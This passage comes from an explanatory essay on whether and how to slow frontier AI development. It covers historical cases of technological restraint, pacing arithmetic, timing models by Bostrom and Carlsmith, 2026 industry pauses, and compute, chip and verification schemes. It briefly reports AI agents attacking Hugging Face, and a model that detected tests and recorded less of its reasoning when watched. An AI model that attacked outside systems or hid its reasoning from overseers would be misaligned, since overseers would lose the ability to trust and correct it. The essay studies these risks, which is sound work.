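| Risky DNA experiments | Small, a short delay | Often, since scientists publish | Fairly few laboratories | Safer experiments | No |
| Human cloning | Small | Not easily | No | Other ways to have children | No |
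| Heritable gene editing | Small so far, but growing | Not easily | No | Embryo screening, for most couples | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Often | Yes, for bomb fuel | An ally's protection, for some | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Hardly at all | No | Nuclear weapons | No |
| Supersonic airliner | Small, perhaps negative | Yes | Yes | Ordinary jets | No |
| Nuclear power | Large | Yes | Yes | Coal, gas and later renewables | Partly |

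Restraint did not require a disaster. Biologists paused their research before any accident, and the cloning of Dolly, which prompted limits on human cloning, harmed nobody. American opposition to nuclear power began long before Chernobyl, though disasters helped turn opposition into national bans elsewhere. Restraint did not require a small number of suppliers either, since many clinics could attempt to clone a human.

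A small advantage or a decent substitute seems to matter more. In every case in the table, those who held back either gave up little or had a substitute that did much of the same job. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the advantage was very large, and restraint was only partial. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and I would not use the table to predict other cases.

### What AI shares with these cases

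Like nuclear weapons, AI has few suppliers, which makes it easier to limit. Only a few companies can train frontier models or make the chips for them, though falling costs will weaken this advantage.

Cheating on a limit on AI training would be partly visible. A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that one training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* replies that nuclear inspections were never complete either. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals until February 2026, each side opened only part of its forces to the other. The article sees a lack of trust and political will as the main obstacle, and suggests that countries could begin by submitting only their riskiest models for testing. That is a fair answer to people who demand perfect inspection,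 but AI models are harder to inspect than warheads, which can be counted.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a visible warning about AI. It killed nobody, and its effect on public opinion may be hard to steer. AI Impacts notes that much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, though it was also a strong argument for designing better reactors.

AI lacks the two features that seem to have mattered most. Its advantage is broader than in any of the cases, since the same systems could bring military power, profits and faster science. Companies can also expect to keep much of the gain, which was doubtful for the makers of an earlier vaccine. Maas adds that states found it easier to drop projects that were far from complete and earned nothing in the meantime, whereas AI companies sell each model as they build the next. Existing models could be used instead of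 better ones in many jobs, but there is no obvious substitute for a machine that outperforms every human researcher.

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason, according to the columnist Kluth in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is that Washington and Moscow settled into a stable rivalry over decades, while AI has changed too much within months for rivals to do the same.

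Restrictions on AI might also have to be more complete to succeed. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the danger. Six more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since Kennedy spoke, including South Africa, which later gave them up, and nobody has used one in war in that time. If a single uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone, a ban that six developers escaped might delay the danger but would not remove it.

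## What a slowdown would buy and what it would cost

Even a ban that some developers escape could delay dangerous AI for years. How much the delay is worth depends on what people do with the time and what they give up to get it.

### Pacing, pausing, halting and getting ready

Pacing means slowing progress without stopping it, for example with a limit on training compute that rises a little each year. A pause stops progress for a set time, and a halt stops it with no end date. People can also prepare the means to do any of these without using them.

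The AI company employees who signed July's petition wanted that kind of preparation. They asked the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this let people sign without agreeing on what should happen next. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought countries might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

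If a threshold is D years away at today's pace, slowing progress to a fraction s of that pace puts it D/s years away. A pause of P years delays it by at most P years.

| | Threshold 2 years away | Threshold 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's pace | 4 years | 10 years |
| One-tenth of today's pace | 20 years | 50 years |
| One-year pause, then today's pace | 3 years | 6 years |

Pacing therefore gains more time the earlier it starts. The same arithmetic holds if progress is accelerating, since halving the speed parameter *a* in the formula for hyperbolic growth doubles the time left before the curve reaches infinity.

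*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing AI so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would begin as soon as possible and last until superintelligence arrived, so nobody would have to pick the right moment to start or stop.

### Is a few years' delay worth having?

The economist Noah Smith used this arithmetic to argue against slowing down. In November 2026 he wrote that halving the pace would delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He joked that people could spend the extra years with their families and try some new restaurants, but said only a complete halt would prevent the explosion. He thought frightened governments might manage a slowdown but never a halt.

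Smith also doubted that researchers could make good use of the extra years. He accepted that if AI progress stayed steady, slowing down might help alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) catch up. But he argued that in an intelligence explosion the research would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would determine its own aims.

He is right that slowing down doesn't remove the threshold, but many advocates of pacing want any explosion to start from a system that people can trust. An AI that designs its successor brings its own aims to the design, and people build the first AI in the chain. Extra years to work on that AI could matter enormously, or hardly at all if researchers don't know how to use them. A slowdown could also continue past the threshold, since AI that improves itself still needs chips. Halving the pace is a mild slowdown.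 At a tenth of today's pace, Smith's date of 2028 becomes about 2046, though a slowdown that severe would be much harder to enforce.

### Early months and late months

A commenter called Nick, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, used to think that slowing AI was like slightly delaying a roller coaster. In his view, pausing for a year at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and came to think that six more months might decide the outcome.

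Better AI helps safety researchers by doing some of their work and by letting them study systems close to the ones they fear. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" that would take advantage of this by coming just before dangerous AI.

In one scenario in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), safety work cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 5% a year until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available. Researchers then have the real system to test, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. At these rates, a month of safety work just after AGI becomes available cuts the risk by nearly 10%, more than twenty times the roughly 0.4% from a month of work before it. Bostrom assumed these rates, and nobody has measured them.

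An early pause might add no useful time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the idea of a critical window, a range of AI abilities in which preparation does the most good. Suppose companies would take a year to pass through it. If they pause for six months before reaching it, they still have only a year inside, or less if they resume at a faster pace. If they instead halve their pace inside the window, they have two years.

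Nobody will know exactly when the window opens, so the essay favors slowdown measures that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. A longer stay in the window is also dangerous, because it gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and other developers more time to build one.

It is also unclear how much safety research AI can do. Models did badly when METR had them design tests of AI, which is a good part of a safety researcher's job. And a company that slows down would still have to decide to move its AI agents from improving models to making them safe.

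*Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests starting with a one-month pause, which the leading country might manage alone without losing its lead. That country could then decide whether to extend the pause, using more evidence and better AI advice than anyone has today.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) makes a careful case for slowing down. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers don't allow enough of it before each new level of ability, people could permanently lose control of AI. In his view, critics who accept that this could happen but would never slow down have in effect decided that in those cases "our plan is to die".

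A company can restrain itself without anyone's agreement. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. Neither does much about rivals who keep going, so Carlsmith is most interested in collective restraint, through national regulation or agreements between countries.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. Aviation regulators certify planes without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve a company's next model without controlling it or revealing its secrets to competitors. Countries that distrust each other have no neutral regulator of this kind. To judge whether a new American model was safe, inspectors might need to know how it worked, and American officials would assume that anything the inspectors learned would reach China.

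An agreement that only forbids further development, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", avoids this problem. But he thinks countries are less likely to adopt a ban that has no way to approve safe systems, and he doubts that it could last for decades, mainly because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If the leading developers paused while this trend continued, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

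AI would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. He expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research, because the easiest discoveries would come first.

### Overhang

Companies may advance faster after a pause than they did before it. During the pause, manufacturers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, and this unused progress is called an overhang. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that abilities could jump "almost overnight" once companies are free to use it, and that a longer pause would probably lead to a bigger jump. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the same chips would be eight times as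 effective after two years. After such a jump, people would face the new models without having had time to get used to weaker ones.

The size of the jump depends on how the pause ends, and governments could make it smaller by raising a limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once. Under pacing, companies would also use some of the improvements as they came, so fewer would pile up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* acknowledges that the catch-up would not recover all the lost time.

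Overhang is more of a problem for enforcement. As it grows, more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and each gains more by breaking it. This is a good argument against a long pause far from the threshold, but a weaker one against a short pause close to it.

### Careful developers and careless rivals

If only careful developers slow down, the others may take the lead. Grace lists objections from Scott Alexander, including that a campaign by people worried about AI safety would mostly slow the United States. *We're not ready* raises the possibility of a "partial pause", in which some countries stop and others don't. Carlsmith thinks an authoritarian government that got ahead could gain lasting military and economic dominance, and that people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down carries this risk.

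A developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind. One that is four months ahead can stop for four months or work at half pace for eight, and either choice delays its arrival at the threshold by four months. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months long.

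Gaining more time than that requires rivals to slow down too, and they may prefer to if they believe everyone else will. In principle, an agreement could keep each country in its current position, but Carlsmith doubts that this would fully work, since the countries behind would have time to catch up.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Some versions would merge the leading projects into one, and others would rely on a single country strong enough to force the rest to comply. Checking for secret work on algorithms would be worse, because that work needs no large building that a satellite could spot. He thinks the surveillance required to rule it out, even within one country, would be "extremely scary".

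Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because the people in charge could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end. If enforcement were strict worldwide, nobody elsewhere could go ahead without them.

The best reply is that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins it. A slowdown would give countries time to strengthen checks on whoever controls advanced AI. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and writing an expiry date into any agreement, though he doesn't claim that these measures would be enough.

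The danger also depends on how strict the slowdown is. Limiting the largest collections of chips for a few years requires much less surveillance than banning research for decades, but it gains much less time.

### People who cannot wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper.

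His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

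In a second model, people can wait while safety work reduces the risk. These are some of the waiting times that maximise expected years of life:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

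A long delay is worthwhile only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the research hardly helps, waiting gains little, and if it works very quickly, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which the risk falls. He sets m0 at 2.5%, which is one divided by 40 years. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also considers civilisation as a whole, and supposes a 0.1% yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe from causes other than AI, which safe superintelligence would remove. Putting his figures into Bostrom's formula changes the answer dramatically. In each row, the risk starts at 20%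 and falls by 10% a year.

| Who is at risk while waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| People alive today, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Civilisation as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

The second row somewhat overstates the wait, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The third row depends on how much future generations count. Carlsmith calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission", and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best for future generations if delay made extinction less likely.

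The averages also hide a conflict between people with different life expectancies. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the sick and the old, would favour launching sooner. Less advanced AI might reduce the conflict by improving medicine during the slowdown, but Bostrom expects this to take time, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials.

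The statistician Olle Häggström rejected the whole approach in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so his interests are among those Bostrom set out to weigh.

Bostrom does recommend one delay. In his more detailed models, the best plan is usually to develop AGI quickly and then pause before putting it to full use, when safety research is most productive. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%, the pause lasts about nine months, or about sixteen if the risk is 50%. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly managed pause could be worse than none.

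Carlsmith would accept a longer delay, but not an unlimited one. Waiting another year makes civilisation less safe once the year's other dangers add more risk than safety work removes from AI. He therefore disagrees with people who would halt development until there is something like a formal proof of safety. By his figures, each extra year needs to cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, and he thinks researchers could achieve that for at least several years.

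## Attempts to slow AI and the means of enforcing a slowdown

Bostrom and Carlsmith assume in their calculations that people could slow AI down once they decided to. Since 2023, several groups have tried to slow it, first with open letters and more recently with detailed designs for enforcing a slowdown.

### From open letters to a chief executive's essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, signed it. Critics replied that a pause would hold back innovation and help whoever ignored it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). No leading lab paused, and four months after the letter Musk announced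 his own AI company, xAI.

The institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause, but the statement's ban had no end date. No government adopted the proposal.

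By 2026 some AI developers were also asking for a way to slow down. In June Anthropic proposed a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to do so. Earlier that year the company had loosened its own promise to stop work that might be dangerous, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition for the tools to slow AI if necessary, followed on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives signed it too. Some of them had considerable control over the pace themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the tools without waiting for the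 government.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought the 2023 letter had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

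His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

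The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*). Musk later qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but the company can still use the model to build the next one.

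### Objections

President Trump called the effort to slow AI a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast about AI. The researcher Nathan Lambert, a guest on the podcast, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is pacing it. He still preferred "pace" to "pause" as a goal. The speakers also asked whether Chinese companies would slow down, since Zhipu and Moonshot were carrying on as before.

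Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. If the leading companies agreed to hold back new models, they would look much like a cartel limiting production. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult. He suggested that governments could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

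Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits the leading company. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

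Pressure from investors also makes a slowdown harder. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an outside estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and the company has to earn the money to pay for them. The paper's conclusion that capital "will not let the companies slow down" is too strong, because two of them slowed down a little in the following months.

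### What the companies did

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause had a "real competitive cost". At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its alignment standards. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

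Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, was less impressed by OpenAI's record. She described an earlier decision by the company to release an Astra model although outside testers could not say whether it was safe. The testers had found that the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also noted that since 2025 the company's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

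Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, in a sequel to Amodei's essay. It had delayed pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of development, from November to at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it used the time to move staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

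Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer close to worthless. He supposed that a runaway might take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with about a year and a half for six 90-day waits. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate.

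In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and some of his colleagues on *AI 2027* welcomed the sequel but disagreed with its reasoning. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replied that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement was probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and raced ahead, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

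The disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligent system. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States could perhaps gain that much time by itself. If it takes ten years, no country will gain enough time by acting alone.

### What governments agreed

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures may make the companies more careful, but none limits how fast they develop AI.

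After a summit in September, the United States and China also announced regular discussions about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A channel for reporting incidents is useful in a crisis, but neither government has offered to slow down.

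### Whether progress has slowed

There is little sign of a slowdown so far. METR finished its work at Anthropic almost seven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Those figures are too early to reflect the latest delays. Training a leading model takes months, so a run that starts in January instead of November will probably not affect published test scores until the middle of 2027. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times. If other companies do the same, public scores could flatten while their internal research continues at full speed. Outsiders would then need the kind of internal data that METR saw to judge a slowdown.

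### Limits on training compute

The simplest legal limit is a cap on the computation in a single training run, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. California and the European Union use such counts to decide which developers face extra safety duties. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, and neither forbids training above it.

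A threshold works because large training runs need large fleets of chips. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days for 100,000 chips and nearly eight years for 1,000. A regulator therefore only has to find the few organisations with very large fleets and check that none of them reports one big run as several small ones.

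As algorithms improve, a regulator has to keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which nobody can enforce the limit.

The threshold also does not account for what happens after pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, examined the shift in computation from pre-training to inference (running the trained model). A company can improve a model by letting it reason for longer or by using its worked answers for further training, so the amount of computation used in pre-training is a weaker guide to the model's final capabilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats limits on training, on inference and on later adjustment of a model as separate capacities that governments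 may need. Limits on training alone would not restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists.

Amodei would rather limit models' capabilities. He proposes that an agency set thresholds beyond which companies could not train or deploy models without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for the thresholds. OpenAI made a similar proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, but it relied on an agreement between labs, whereas Amodei wanted a law.

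OpenAI suggested measuring ability mainly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it always gave the right word a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

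Perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted. OpenAI also calculates its scores with private code, so outsiders can't check them (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). Other ability tests have the weakness Rodriguez described, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Regulators can measure computation quite accurately, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and they can't yet reliably measure ability, which they care about more.

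### Limits on chips

Governments can also limit who gets advanced AI chips. The United States restricts their export to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

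Some evidence suggests that the restrictions hurt Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Hashim, in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, argues that the United States can choose to slow Chinese developers down as long as they train on American chips.

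To enforce the rules, officials have to detect smuggled chips and identify customers who rent computing power through other companies. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require advanced chips to report their location. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely, so cloud companies also have to know who their customers are.

Chinese developers can also get around the limits by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computation than training a comparable model from scratch. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

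Chip controls slow one country but don't limit how fast the leading companies can go. Controls that only widen the American lead will not slow frontier AI development unless American companies use that lead to proceed more cautiously.

### Checking that nobody cheats

A slowdown that binds rivals needs verification, which has precedents. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But in the proposal the Los Angeles Times covered, Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continued development during a pause could take the lead.

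Inspectors would have to count the chips each country declares, look for hidden ones, and find out what the declared chips are used for. The last task is hard because the same chips can train a model or run one. Most proposals would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart without reading private data.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three methods, any one of which might be good enough:

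- **Proof of work or memory.** The chips show that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computation. A cheat would have only 5% left, so a training run that normally took 100 days would take five and a half years.
- **Wiping the memory every few minutes.** Training builds up small changes to a model over weeks, and frequent wiping would destroy them.
- **Repeating the calculations.** Inspectors run some of the same requests again and compare the answers. Machines training a model together have to exchange data, and they could hide it in what look like ordinary answers. The checks would have to cut this hidden capacity to below 0.01%.

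When the essay came out, nobody had built a demonstration that reached any of these levels. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort if inspectors don't trust the monitoring, countries could switch off their AI chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to check but very expensive, because businesses would lose the AI they already use.

Hidden data centres are a problem for all of these methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheat who works out better algorithms on a small secret cluster and then uses them for a larger run on monitored machines. Inspectors might catch the large run, but they would miss it if it took place on a secret cluster big enough for training. Inspectors could also scan the requests people send to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Running a model needs few chips, though, so the scan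 would be convincing only if it covered nearly every cluster in the world.

An agreement may not need perfect detection if cheating takes long enough. *AI breakout time* borrows this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Negotiators wanted Iran to be about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react if it broke the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 after a change of government, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

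### Why a pause gets harder to keep

The time available to react to cheating can shrink during a pause even if everyone complies. The economist Li Gan calculated how fast in a model of two countries, one six months behind the other (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*). Both stop improving AI but keep installing chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, a country that started cheating after a two-year pause would do its own research four times as fast as when the pause began.

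In the model, a follower that cheated at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. A follower that cheated after two years would need 5.74 months. The time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because some of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and extra chips don't speed up the copying.

The leader has to notice cheating and respond before the follower catches up. As that window shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

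| Conditions | How long both countries can gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not at all |

None of these is close to the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the pause in order to make growth safe. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs to illustrate the model, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since more chips make a secret project faster.

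Gan also found that a follower with as many chips as the leader would initially need 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So export controls, which the United States adopted to stay ahead, could also make a truce easier to enforce. But China would have reason to demand their removal as a condition of signing.

### The hardwired pause

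The window in Gan's model shrinks because the countries go on adding chips that can train models. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan to stop making such chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian, who had analysed METR's time horizons, and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Their "hardwired" pause would last about ten years:

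1. The United States, China and preferably other countries agree to stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
2. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training needs. Some could have a single approved model built permanently into the circuits.
3. Governments register the training-capable chips that already exist and check that nobody is training on them.
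4. As the new chips become available, owners retire the old ones.

During a pause, people could go on using AI, and data centres would still earn money. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few companies want one while a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that objection.

The plan depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and that ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Inspectors would watch a few factories and suppliers rather than every computer. To find existing chips, they could follow purchase records and tax returns, since a business that hides $10 million of equipment from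 the tax authorities gives up a large deduction.

Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. In his view, anyone trying to go well beyond Astra would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, or convince the world that they were using them for something else.

That comparison is fair today, but more efficient algorithms might change it. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites, three chips could do the work of 100,000 after ten years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without new chips to experiment on, and if each halving took three years, matching Astra would still take about 10,000 chips. The length of a safe pause therefore depends mostly on a rate that nobody can predict. The researchers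 accept this, saying the pause could last a decade or more depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

In its early years, until factories produce enough inference-only chips, the pause relies on checking existing chips, and Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still under development. An incomplete count of those chips could also cause the agreement to fail. Companies that own today's approved models would become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them.

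The hardwired pause would not make existing models safer. Their owners could still run more copies or let them think for longer, and criminals could still misuse them. The proposal also assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can be sure the other has stopped. Holliday thought political will might be the hardest part, though he said policymakers' view of what is reasonable might change rapidly if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

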